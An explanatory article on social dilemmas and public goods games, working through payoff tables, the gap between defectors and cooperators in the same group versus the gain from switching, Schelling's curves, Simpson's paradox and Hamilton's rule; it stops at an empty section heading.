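# Social dilemmas in mixed populations: when defectors earn more than cooperators

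## What is a social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. A cooperator makes a sacrifice that benefits the group, either by contributing something or by limiting their use of a shared resource. A defector, or free rider, does not make that sacrifice but still shares the benefit. *Social Dilemmas* (1980), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, gives an example from Eugene, Oregon, where residents are asked to cycle or walk during pollution alerts. Each resident does better by driving, because one more car adds almost nothing to the smog and a cyclist breathes the drivers' exhaust anyway. But all of them are worse off if everyone drives than if no one does.

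Overfishing and listening to public radio without paying for it are both social dilemmas. Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013) give these examples in *The psychology of social dilemmas* and note that economists, biologists, political scientists and mathematicians have each produced a large literature on the problem. Most of this work starts from the same two-person game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

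Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on military strategy. They had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story about prisoners so that an audience of psychologists could follow it. Two people who committed a crime together sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves three years. If both confess, each serves two years. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can prove only a minor charge and each serves one year.

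Staying silent is cooperation, since it helps the partner, and confessing is defection. Game theorists use standard letters for the four possible payoffs: T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator, R for the reward of mutual cooperation, P for the punishment of mutual defection, and S for the "sucker's" payoff of cooperating alone.

| First prisoner's choice | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
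|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | R: 1 year | S: 3 years |
| Confesses | T: goes free | P: 2 years |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. A payoff is what a player receives, such as money, food, offspring, points or, in this case, years of freedom, regardless of how the player feels about it. A utility is a number that represents what a player prefers, and it may also reflect fairness, risk or other people's payoffs. A prisoner who could not bear to betray a friend might get more utility from staying silent, even though confessing has the higher payoff. Researchers disagree about whether payoff or utility should determine who "gains".

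If the first prisoner's partner stays silent, confessing means going free instead of serving one year (T > R). If the partner confesses, confessing means serving two years instead of three (P > S). Confessing therefore strictly dominates silence, since a strategy strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that players need to know only their own payoffs to reason this way, not their partner's payoffs or likely choice.

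The partner faces the same table and reasons the same way, so both confess and each serves two years, when by staying silent they could each have served one. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (Ye, Zino and Cao, 2026) defines a Nash equilibrium in terms of best responses. A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff given what everyone else has chosen. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Mutual confession is an equilibrium because a prisoner who switched to silence would serve three years instead of two. Mutual silence is not, because either prisoner could confess and go free. If only one confesses, the silent prisoner would do better to confess too. The game therefore has one equilibrium, and both players would prefer mutual silence to it.

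All this applies to a game played once. Flood and Dresher's two colleagues played a hundred rounds and did not defect in every round, which Flood and Dresher saw as a possible counterexample to equilibrium theory. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds make a different game, so the players' behaviour did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single round.

### Dawes's definition for many players

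Dawes thought the repeated two-person game was a poor model for smog or overpopulation. With two players, all the harm of defecting lands on one person, who knows who did it and can retaliate in the next round. In most social dilemmas, the harm spreads thinly over many people, and the defector may stay anonymous. Dawes therefore defined social dilemmas for any number of players, N, each of whom either cooperates or defects.

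Let D(m) be the payoff to each defector when m players cooperate, and let C(m) be the payoff to each cooperator when m players cooperate, counting that cooperator among the m. A game is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions:

$$D(m) > C(m+1) \quad \text{for every } m \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } N-1$$

$$D(0) < C(N)$$

The "+1" is there because a player's own choice changes the number of cooperators. Suppose m other people cooperate. If I defect, the group has m cooperators and I earn D(m). If I cooperate, it has m+1 and I earn C(m+1). So D(m) > C(m+1) means that I earn more by defecting however many others cooperate, which makes defection the dominant strategy. D(0) < C(N) means that everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. Dawes called the outcome of these dominant strategies a deficient equilibrium because every player prefers universal cooperation.

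In his three-player "take some" game, the players simultaneously hold up either a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3, but each of the three players, including the holder, then pays a $1 fine for it. Blue is cooperation and red is defection.

| Blue chips (cooperators) | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
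| 3 | $1 | – | $3 |
| 2 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| 1 | –$1 | $1 | $1 |
| 0 | – | $0 | $0 |

With two blue chips and one red, for example, each blue player gets $1 and pays one fine, which leaves nothing, while the red player gets $3 and pays one fine, which leaves $2. Comparing each defector's payoff with the cooperator's payoff one row up shows that red is dominant, because it always earns a player $1 more than blue. A player whose two companions both hold up blue earns $2 with red and $1 with blue. If only one companion holds up blue, the player earns $1 with red and $0 with blue. If neither does, the player earns $0 with red and loses $1 with blue. But if all three choose red, they earn nothing, and if all three choose blue, they earn $1 each. A player who changes from blue to red collects $2 more and pays $1 more in fines, for a net gain of $1, but the other two players pay $2 more in fines between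 them. So every such change makes the group $1 poorer.

All these comparisons are between one person's payoff and what the same person would have earned by choosing differently. Dawes wanted to compare payoffs this way because comparing them between people can be hard. For example, it is hard to say how much smog in a cyclist's lungs equals a driver's convenience. His conditions do not include a comparison between a defector's payoff and that of the cooperator next to him.

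Some later definitions require defectors to earn more than the cooperators in their group. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) require this of a three-player dilemma, and separately require that a cooperator gains by switching to defection. Either requirement can be met without the other. At one of the settings they simulate, a lone defector earns 2.2 and the two cooperators in the group earn 1.2 each, but a cooperator who switched to defection would earn only 0.7. The cooperators earn less than the defector but have no reason to switch. Sadekar and colleagues call this a relaxed social dilemma, and it does not meet Dawes's definition.

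Van Lange and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers any situation in which defecting is at times tempting and everyone is worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. This includes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the best reply to a driver who will not swerve is to swerve. It also includes the Assurance game, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. Neither game has a dominant strategy, so neither is a social dilemma in Dawes's stricter sense.

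### The public goods game

Dawes's review also contains a "give some" game, in which each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. If all give, each ends up with $12, and if all keep, each has $8, but a player always earns $8 more by keeping. Economists and biologists more often study a close relative, the public goods game. Each of N players either keeps an amount c or contributes it to a common pot. The contributions are multiplied by a return factor r (other authors write "multiplication factor" or "enhancement factor"), and the pot is then shared equally among all N players, contributors or not. If k players contribute, the payoffs are

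$$\text{defector: } \frac{rkc}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{cooperator: } \frac{rkc}{N} - c$$

*Plasticity facilitates sustainable growth in the commons* gives the formulas in this form, with payoff standing for reproductive success, so players who earn more leave more offspring. In laboratories the payoff is usually money, and each player starts with a sum to spend. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional version, in which four players start with 20 tokens each and can contribute any number of them, with a return factor of 1.6. An equal starting sum raises everyone's payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between payoffs.

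For example, with five players, a contribution of 10 and a return factor of 3, each contribution adds 30 to the pot, which gives every player 6.

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | –4 | 6 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 40 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 60 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |

Whether such a game is a dilemma depends on the return factor r. A player who contributes 10 gets 6 back through the pot and loses 4. In general, the net cost of contributing is c(1 – r/N), the expression in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, and it is positive only when r is smaller than N. If r is 6 instead, a player who contributes 10 gets 12 back from that contribution. A purely selfish player would then contribute, and the conflict between self-interest and the group's interest disappears.

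If all contribute, each earns c(r – 1), which is above zero only when r is larger than 1. With a return factor of one half, five contributors would put in 50, share out 25 and lose 5 each, so the group does best when nobody contributes. The game is a social dilemma only when 1 < r < N. Group size matters as well as the return factor. With r = 3 and only two players, a contribution of 10 returns 15 to the contributor, so there is no dilemma. With r = 1.5 and two players, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 7.5, R = 5, P = 0 and S = –2.5.

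Public goods and common-pool resources can both be social dilemmas. A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone in the group, including people who did nothing to produce it, and enjoying it does not use it up. A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery or a pasture, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. People cooperate by contributing to a public good or by limiting what they take from a common-pool resource, such as the herdsmen's pasture in Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons".

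### The puzzle of mixed groups

People seldom know beforehand what sort of group they will be in. The expected payoff of a choice is its average payoff over all the groups or partners a player may meet, weighted by their probability. Suppose a player of the five-person game is equally likely to meet four cooperators or four defectors. Defecting would earn 24 or 0, an expected payoff of 12. Cooperating would earn 20 or –4, an expected payoff of 8. The expected payoff of cooperating is still 4 lower, because the odds are the same for both choices.

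A mixed population contains both cooperators and defectors, and x is the fraction who cooperate. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind watched such mixtures form among 120 people playing a video game in groups of five. Players earned points by picking apples in an orchard, and the apples grew faster when somebody left to clean a polluted river. Players who cleaned more than their group's average picked roughly one apple fewer than their companions for each extra step of cleaning. But members picked about 3.7 more apples each for every extra step in their group's average.

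The video game was not a perfect social dilemma in Dawes's sense. A lone cleaner in a group of five picked 150 apples on average, compared with 110 each in groups where nobody cleaned, so defecting was not always better for the individual. The reversal between individuals and groups still appeared.

The five-player table shows the same reversal. In every group that contains both kinds of player, each defector earns 10 more than each cooperator, but five cooperators earn 20 each while five defectors earn nothing. A cooperator in a group with one defector earns 14, which is 10 less than the defector earns but more than anyone earns in a group where nobody contributes.

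## Why does a defector earn more than the cooperators in the same group?

A defector earns more than the cooperators in the same group because all of them receive an equal share of the pot, but the defector has not contributed to it. From here on, each player in the five-player game starts with 10 and either keeps it or contributes it. The return factor is still 3, so each contribution adds 6 to every player's payoff. In a group with k cooperators, a cooperator ends up with 6k and a defector with 10 + 6k. Every payoff is 10 higher than in the earlier table, which left out the starting sum.

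| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 90 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 | 110 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 | 130 |
| 5 | 30 | – | 150 |

A defector earns more because everyone in the group gets the same share of the pot, but the defector also keeps the 10 that a cooperator contributes. With three cooperators and two defectors, the pot is 90 and each share is 18, so a cooperator ends up with 18 and a defector with 28. The difference is 10 in every mixed group. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008) state more generally in *Ecological public goods games* that, in any group, a cooperator's payoff is a defector's payoff minus the contribution c. This difference doesn't depend on the return factor or the size of the group.

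### The same-group gap and the switching gain

A cooperator who earns 10 less than a defector would gain only 4 by defecting. Suppose Ann is one of the three cooperators and earns 18. If she keeps her money instead, the pot falls from 90 to 60 and everyone's share falls from 18 to 12. Ann ends up with 22, 4 more than before. She now earns as much as the other two defectors, mostly because their payoffs have fallen from 28 to 22.

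The same-group gap is how much more a defector earns than a cooperator in the same group. The switching gain is how much a player would gain by defecting instead of cooperating while everyone else's choice stays fixed. In a public goods game they are

$$\text{same-group gap} = c = 10 \qquad\qquad \text{switching gain} = c\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right) = 4$$

The same-group gap exceeds the switching gain by 6, the part of a contribution that comes back to the contributor through the pot. In the table, the same-group gap is the difference between the two payoffs in a row. The switching gain is the defector's payoff one row up minus the cooperator's payoff, because a cooperator who defects leaves the group with one fewer cooperator.

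Other tables use a different layout, which makes the two easy to confuse. In the experiment described in *Ripples in the pond*, participants played company representatives who could each put 50 tokens into an environmental fund or keep them. Every contribution of 50 paid 30 tokens to each member of the group, so a contributor got back 0.6 of the contribution, the same proportion as in the five-player game. The payoffs depended on how many of the other three players contributed:

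| Own choice | No others contribute | One other | Two others | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Keep | 50 | 80 | 110 | 140 |

Each column holds the other players' choices fixed, so the difference of 20 within a column is what a player gains by switching from contributing to defecting. Within the same group, a defector earns 50 more than a cooperator. If only one person contributes, that person has no contributors among the other players and earns 30, while the three who kept their tokens each have one and earn 80.

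Breaking the five-player game into pairs also explains the defector's lead of 10. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, shows that one public goods game among N players gives the same payoffs as a set of prisoner's dilemmas in which each player meets each of the other N – 1 once. With five players, a contribution of 10 and a return factor of 3, a cooperator in each pair pays 1 to give the partner 6. Someone who cooperates with all four partners therefore pays 4 in total, which is the switching gain. In the group with three cooperators, Ann receives 6 from each of the other two, while a defector receives 6 from each of the three, including Ann. The defector therefore earns 10 more than Ann, which is the 4 she pays plus the 6 she gives the defector.

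### When contributing pays but defectors still lead

If the return factor is larger than the group size, the gain from switching to defection becomes negative, but the gap between defectors and cooperators in the same group doesn't change. With a return factor of 6, each contribution is worth 12 to every player, so in a group with three cooperators each cooperator earns 36 and each defector earns 46, a gap of 10. A defector who contributed instead would earn 48, so everyone does best by contributing.

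Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002) invented an example in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*. Two riders enter a tandem bicycle race and will split the $20 prize if they win. Either rider can spend $1 on special shoes, and each pair raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. If one rider buys shoes and the other wears sneakers, the rider in sneakers can expect $5, while the buyer can expect $4 after paying for the shoes. But the rider in sneakers could have expected $9 by buying shoes too.

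In biology, where payoffs are numbers of offspring, the choice between the same-group gap and the switching gain affects what counts as altruism. David Sloan Wilson calls cooperation "strong altruism" if it helps the group but the cooperator loses by it, and "weak altruism" if the cooperator gains but the other members gain more. Contributing is strong altruism at a return factor of 3 and weak altruism at 6. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith note that some biologists would not call the weak kind altruism, because the cooperator gains from it. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains why in terms of kin selection, the theory that self-sacrifice can spread because it helps relatives who carry the same genes. In that theory, an act is a sacrifice only if it lowers the actor's own number of offspring, however many the neighbours have. Weak altruism raises the actor's number.

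Kerr and Godfrey-Smith suggest imagining yourself as the last person to join a group whose other four members have already chosen. Joining as a cooperator rather than a defector changes your payoff by the switching gain. If you want the highest payoff, how much more the group's defectors earn than its cooperators is irrelevant to your choice.

The gap between a defector's earnings and the cooperators' matters to people who want to come first in their group. Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The “Spite” Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, tested whether people would give up money to stay ahead of others. Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, repeated the experiment in Shanghai and compared the results with the original ones from Japan. In groups of seven, each student received 10 units per round and could invest any number of them. In ten rounds,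 each unit invested paid 0.7 to every member of the group, so investing nothing earned the most money. In another ten rounds, each unit paid about 1.43 to every member, so investing everything earned the most money, but investing nothing still gave a student the best rank in the group.

In the original experiment, people held back at least as much in the high-return rounds as they invested in the low-return rounds. Saijo and Nakamura interpreted this as spite. The Chinese students invested more than the Japanese students at both returns. According to statistical tests, the Japanese students' average investment in the high-return rounds was below 7.7 units out of 10 in groups that had played the low-return rounds first, and below 6.1 in groups that had not. The corresponding upper limits for the Chinese students were 9.3 and 7.7.

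Confusion, as well as spite, could explain why students invested less than everything. When investing everything is the best choice, every mistake lowers the investment, so a confused student looks just like a spiteful one. Students invested more after ten rounds of practice, which suggests that confusion played some part. Saijo and colleagues also mention a Canadian study that used the same design and found no spite. But the difference between the Japanese and Chinese students is harder to explain by confusion alone, since they had the same instructions and payoffs.

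### What each type earns on average in random groups

So far the comparisons have been within one group. To compare cooperators with defectors across a whole population, one also has to know which groups they end up in. In a well-mixed population, groups form at random, so cooperators and defectors meet the same kind of partners on average. If a fraction x of a large population cooperates, the probability that exactly k of a player's four companions cooperate is

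$$\binom{4}{k}x^k(1-x)^{4-k}$$

This probability does not depend on what the player does. If half the population cooperates, for example, the possibilities are as follows.

| Cooperators among the other four | Probability | Player earns by cooperating | Player earns by defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 30 | 34 |
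| **Average** | | **18** | **22** |

For any x, a player has 4x cooperating companions on average, and each of them is worth 6. A defector adds this to the 10 they kept. A cooperator adds it to the 6 that came back from their own contribution. The expected payoffs are therefore

$$\text{defector: } 10 + 24x \qquad\qquad \text{cooperator: } 6 + 24x$$

Hauert and colleagues derive the general result that defectors earn more on average than cooperators if and only if r < N. Both types expect the same amount from their companions, so their expected payoffs differ only in what each player gets from their own choice.

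Defectors lead by 10 in every mixed group but by only 4 on average, because a cooperator's group always contains at least one cooperator. Including the player, a cooperator's group has 1 + 4x cooperators on average, and a defector's group has 4x. The extra cooperator adds 6 to everyone's payoff in the group, which reduces the average lead from 10 to 4. With a return factor of 6, the extra cooperator adds 12, so cooperators average 2 more than defectors (12 + 48x against 10 + 48x), even though they earn 10 less than defectors in every mixed group. The calculation would change if cooperators met other cooperators more often than defectors did, because the two types would then have different numbers of cooperating companions.

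Defectors earn 4 more than cooperators in the same population, but cooperators in one population can earn more than defectors in another. The average payoff in a population is 10 + 20x, so it is higher where more people cooperate. Cooperators in a population where three quarters cooperate earn 24 on average, while defectors in a population where half cooperate earn 22. This happens whenever the fraction of cooperators in the first population is higher by more than one sixth (about 17 percentage points).

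The defectors' lead is the same at every share x of cooperators only because a contribution is worth the same to whoever receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses a pairwise game where the benefit differs. Two altruists get 11 offspring each, two selfish organisms get 5 each, and in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist none. With random pairing, altruists average 11x offspring and selfish organisms 5 + 15x, so the selfish lead grows from 5 when altruists are rare to 9 when they are common. It grows because having an altruistic partner instead of a selfish one adds 15 offspring for a selfish organism but only 11 for an altruist.

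### Small populations

These averages assume a population so large that one person makes no difference to x. In a small population, a cooperator meets slightly fewer cooperators than a defector does, because nobody can be their own partner. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for the donation game in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*. In this game, a cooperator pays a cost c to give a partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does neither.

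Suppose i members of a population of M cooperate and partners meet at random. A cooperator has i – 1 cooperators among M – 1 possible partners, and a defector has i. Their expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperator: } \frac{(i-1)b}{M-1} - c \qquad\qquad \text{defector: } \frac{ib}{M-1}$$

Cooperators therefore earn c + b/(M – 1) less than defectors, however many cooperators there are. The second term corrects for the finite population. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 6, the gap is 7 in a population of two, 2.5 in a population of five and about 1.06 in a population of 101. A cooperator who switches to defection gains 1 in all three populations, because the player's partners stay the same.

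Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar formula for the public goods game with groups drawn at random from a population of M. Defectors lead on average by

$$c\left(1 - \frac{r(M-N)}{N(M-1)}\right)$$

For the game with five players, a contribution of 10 and a return factor of 3, this gives the following.

| Population size | Defectors' average lead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 5 |
| 100 | 4.2 |
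| Very large | 4 |

When the whole population is a single group of five, defectors' average lead over cooperators equals the same-group gap. As the population grows, this lead approaches the switching gain.

So in a small population, the type that earns more on average may not be the better choice for a player. With a return factor of 6, each player earns 2 more by contributing, whatever the size of the population. But the formula shows that defectors earn more on average in any population of fewer than 25. At 25 the two types earn the same, and in larger populations cooperators earn more.

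### Schelling's curves

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) drew many-person dilemmas as two curves, one for a player's payoff from defecting and one for the payoff from cooperating. The horizontal axis is the number of other people who cooperate. In a many-person prisoner's dilemma, as he defined it, both curves rise to the right because everyone benefits when others cooperate. The defectors' curve is always higher, but its left end, where nobody cooperates, is lower than the right end of the cooperators' curve, where everybody does.

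In the five-player game, a defector earns 10 + 6m and a cooperator earns 6 + 6m, where m is the number of other cooperators. The switching gain is therefore 4 for every m, but in other dilemmas it can vary with m. In Schelling's whaling example, the gain from staying outside an agreement grows as more whalers restrict their catch. In his lighthouse example, the members split the bill, so the gain from staying out shrinks as each new member makes it cheaper to join.

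*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plots Schelling's curves for groups of five AI agents, all running on OpenAI's language model GPT-6-Luna, in two video games. The researchers told some agents to care about the whole group and the others to care only about their own score, and varied the number of each from none to five. In a game about harvesting apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, an agent earned more by defecting however many of its companions cooperated. In a river-cleaning game like the one that Hughes and colleagues gave to people, the curves crossed. An agent whose four companions all defected earned more by cooperating, because otherwise nobody cleaned the river and there were few apples to eat. An agent whose four companions all cooperated earned more by defecting. Each point on the curves averages only three sampled versions of the game, so the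 exact distances between the curves are uncertain.

Schelling thought it mattered less than it might seem whether the payoff curves for cooperating and defecting cross. If they cross and people adjust their choices, the group settles at the crossing point, where some people cooperate and others defect. Everyone would still earn more if more people cooperated, but nobody would gain by switching alone.

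### The smallest coalition worth joining

Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who, by cooperating while everyone else defects, would each earn more than if nobody cooperated. (In the payoff formulas, k is instead the number of cooperators in a group.) In the five-player game, each player earns 10 if everyone defects. A lone cooperator earns 6, but two cooperators earn 12 each, so Schelling's k is 2. The three defectors then earn 22 each.

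The pair's agreement is worth making, but it isn't stable, because either member could leave and earn 16 while the other stayed and earned 6. Schelling's k therefore applies to a group that can make a binding agreement. Schelling noted that the group's members may well resent the free riders.

Once two players have committed themselves to cooperating, the remaining three face a smaller dilemma. They earn 22 each if none of them joins and 30 each if all three do. If only two join, those two earn 24 each, so a second pair would gain by joining together. The one remaining defector then earns 34, more than the 30 a fifth cooperator would get. Schelling pointed out that a coalition can for this reason be too large. If four players commit themselves at the start, the fifth has no reason to join, but if only three do, the other two would both gain by joining together (30 instead of 28).

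In a public goods game with N players and a return factor of r, cooperators earn more than they would if everyone defected when there are more than N/r of them. A group of 50 with a return factor of 3 needs 17 cooperators. The threshold rises with group size because, with a fixed return factor, each contribution is split among more people. For the lighthouse, Schelling assumed that the light is worth the same to each ship however many others use it, so the number of owners needed to cover its cost stays the same when more ships arrive. He also described a harbour that becomes clogged if more than 40 vessels use it at once. If there are 100 vessels, 90 owners can prevent this by each operating a third of the time, which puts 30 of their vessels and the 10 others in the harbour at once. If there are 120, every owner has to do this.

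### When the group does best with some defectors

In the five-player game, each additional cooperator raises the group total by 20, so the group earns most when everyone cooperates. Schelling showed that in some dilemmas the group earns more when some members defect. In one of his numerical cases, everyone earns 3 if all cooperate. If seven eighths cooperate, the cooperators earn 2.5 each and the defectors earn 7 each, an average of about 3.06.

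Two straight lines match his figures, with x for the fraction who cooperate: 4x – 1 for cooperators and 8x for defectors. Defecting always pays more, and everyone prefers universal cooperation (3) to universal defection (0), so this is a social dilemma in Dawes's sense. The average payoff is

$$x(4x-1) + (1-x)8x = 7x - 4x^2$$

which is highest at x = 7/8. The reason is that an additional cooperator is worth twice as much to each defector as to each cooperator. When nearly everyone cooperates, there are few defectors left to benefit, and the last few people to cooperate give up more than they add.

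Schelling suggested smallpox vaccination as a real example. Each vaccination carried a small risk, and the protection it gave others levelled off before everyone was vaccinated, so the best outcome for the population probably left some people unvaccinated. Those people would get the protection without the risk. Somebody would have to choose them, and parents who knew the target vaccination rate would prefer their own children to be among the unvaccinated.

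He described three ways to share the gain. People could take turns defecting, draw lots, or have the defectors compensate the cooperators. Sharing matters even more in dilemmas where the total payoff is highest with fewer than k people cooperating, because without it the cooperators would earn less than if everybody had defected.

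## How can cooperators trail in every group and still earn more on average?

Cooperators can earn less than the defectors beside them in every group and still earn more on average if most of them are in the groups that do well. Suppose ten people play the five-player game in two groups, one with four cooperators and one defector, and the other with one cooperator and four defectors.

| Group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
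|---|---|---|
| Four cooperators, one defector | 24 | 34 |
| One cooperator, four defectors | 6 | 16 |
| **Average over all ten players** | **20.4** | **19.6** |

Defectors earn 10 more than cooperators in both groups. But four of the five cooperators earn 24, while four of the five defectors earn 16. Cooperators therefore average (4 × 24 + 6)/5 = 20.4, and defectors average (34 + 4 × 16)/5 = 19.6.

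Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Gardner (2015) recounts a well-known case in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of the women who applied for graduate study than of the men. The gap vanished when researchers looked at each department separately, because women had tended to apply to departments that admitted few applicants.

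Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, apply the name to public goods games. They explain that cooperators can earn enough in groups where everyone cooperates to make up their losses elsewhere, while defectors do badly in groups where everyone defects. Such uniform groups help produce the effect but aren't necessary for it, since both groups in the table are mixed.

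Whether cooperators earn more on average depends on how unevenly the two types are spread across groups. Five cooperators and five defectors can be divided into two groups of five in three ways.

| Cooperators in each group | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average | Cooperators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 and 1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 2 | 15.6 | 24.4 | –8.8 |

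If the ten people draw lots for their groups, there are 252 equally likely ways to fill the first group. Of these, 200 produce the 3–2 division, 50 the 4–1 division and 2 complete separation. Cooperators earn more on average in the last two cases, which occur about one time in five. Averaged over all 252, defectors earn 6.7 more than cooperators, which matches the formula of Nguyen and colleagues for a population of ten.

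### How much assortment cooperators need

Assortment is the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than defectors do. To measure it, let p_C be the average share of cooperators among a cooperator's companions, and let p_D be the same average for a defector's companions. A player's companions do not include the player.

In the 4–1 division, four cooperators each have three cooperators among their four companions, and the fifth has none, so p_C = (4 × 0.75 + 0)/5 = 0.6. One defector has only cooperators as companions, and the other four defectors each have one cooperator among four, so p_D = (1 + 4 × 0.25)/5 = 0.4.

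In a large well-mixed population, p_C and p_D both equal x. When the two types have different companions, p_C and p_D take the place of x in their expected payoffs:

$$\text{cooperator: } 6 + 24p_C \qquad\qquad \text{defector: } 10 + 24p_D$$

Cooperators earn more when 24(p_C – p_D) is greater than 4, that is, when p_C – p_D exceeds 1/6. In the 4–1 division the difference is 0.2, so cooperators lead by 24 × 0.2 – 4 = 0.8, as in the table.

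The same steps work for any public goods game. A player's N – 1 companions each add rc/N to the player's payoff if they cooperate, and cooperating costs the player c(1 – r/N), the switching gain. Cooperators therefore earn more on average when

$$\frac{rc}{N}(N-1)(p_C - p_D) > c\left(1-\frac{r}{N}\right), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_C - p_D > \frac{N-r}{r(N-1)}$$

The contribution c cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the threshold. In groups of five, the threshold is 0.375 at a return factor of 2, about 0.17 at 3 and about 0.06 at 4. It rises with group size because each contributor gets less of their own money back. At a return factor of 3, it is 0.32 in groups of 50 and approaches 1/3 in very large groups.

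When the return factor is above N, the threshold for p_C – p_D is negative, so cooperators can earn more on average even if they meet slightly fewer cooperators than defectors do. In a population of M people who meet at random, p_C – p_D is –1/(M – 1), because nobody can be their own companion. With a return factor of 6 and groups of five, the threshold is –1/24, so the two types earn the same in a population of exactly 25.

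### Hamilton's rule

Biologists know this threshold as a case of Hamilton's rule. The British biologist William Hamilton published the rule in 1964 to explain how natural selection can favour an animal that gives up offspring of its own to help a relative. Cooperation spreads if

$$R\,B > C$$

where C is the cost to the cooperator, B is the benefit to others and R is relatedness. (Biologists write r for relatedness, but here r is the return factor.) Relatedness is one half for siblings and one eighth for cousins, provided that their ancestors did not inbreed.

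Damore and Gore (2012), in *Understanding microbial cooperation*, point out that R describes a whole population and need not refer to family trees. For two types, they define it as p_C – p_D, the probability that a cooperator interacts with a cooperator minus the probability that a defector interacts with a cooperator. In their example, a researcher has ten colonies of bacteria, each from a different strain. If each colony grows in its own test tube, R is 1 because every cell meets only its own kind. If the researcher puts an equal number of cells from every colony into each tube, R is 0.

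In the five-player game, a cooperator pays a net cost of 4 and gives the other four players 6 each, or 24 in total, so Hamilton's rule is R × 24 > 4, or R > 1/6. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* gives the general version for microbes that secrete a shared substance, where the cost is what the producer pays minus the part it gets back, and the benefit is what the rest of its group receives. If payoffs were offspring and kinship were the only source of assortment, cooperation would spread in groups of siblings (R = 1/2) but just fail in groups of cousins (R = 1/8).

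We can compare the benefit of cooperating with its cost by counting either what players receive or what they give. In the 4–1 division, a cooperator receives 24 × 0.6 = 14.4 from companions and a defector receives 24 × 0.4 = 9.6, a difference of 4.8, which exceeds the cost of 4. For the second method, a cooperator gives 24, and multiplying this by a relatedness of 0.2 also yields 4.8. Biologists call the first method neighbour-modulated fitness and the second inclusive fitness, and *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* notes that they usually regard the two as equivalent.

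Adding the two together would count the same benefit twice and put the cooperators' lead at 5.6 instead of 0.8. Wild and West (2026) warn against this mistake in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, a reply to Fromhage and colleagues, who want to replace inclusive fitness with a measure that also includes the help and harm an animal receives from others. Wild and West argue that the new measure gives correct predictions only where two errors cancel out.

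Hamilton's rule is less useful when the benefit of cooperation depends on who receives it, because no single pair of values for cost and benefit works for every proportion of altruists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's pairwise game, where selfish organisms gain more from an altruistic partner than altruists do, altruists need a relatedness above about 0.45 when they are rare, but above 0.6 when nearly everyone is an altruist. At a relatedness of one half, altruists do better than selfish organisms only while they make up less than a quarter of the population.

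Hamilton's rule always holds if researchers read cost and benefit off a straight line fitted to the data. Damore and Gore object that cost and benefit measured this way are no longer properties of the interaction, since they change whenever the mix of groups changes. According to *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, several different lines may fit, each with its own version of the rule, and none of these versions can fail. The rule can fail if researchers instead define cost and benefit by what would have happened had the cooperator behaved differently.

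### Selection within and between groups

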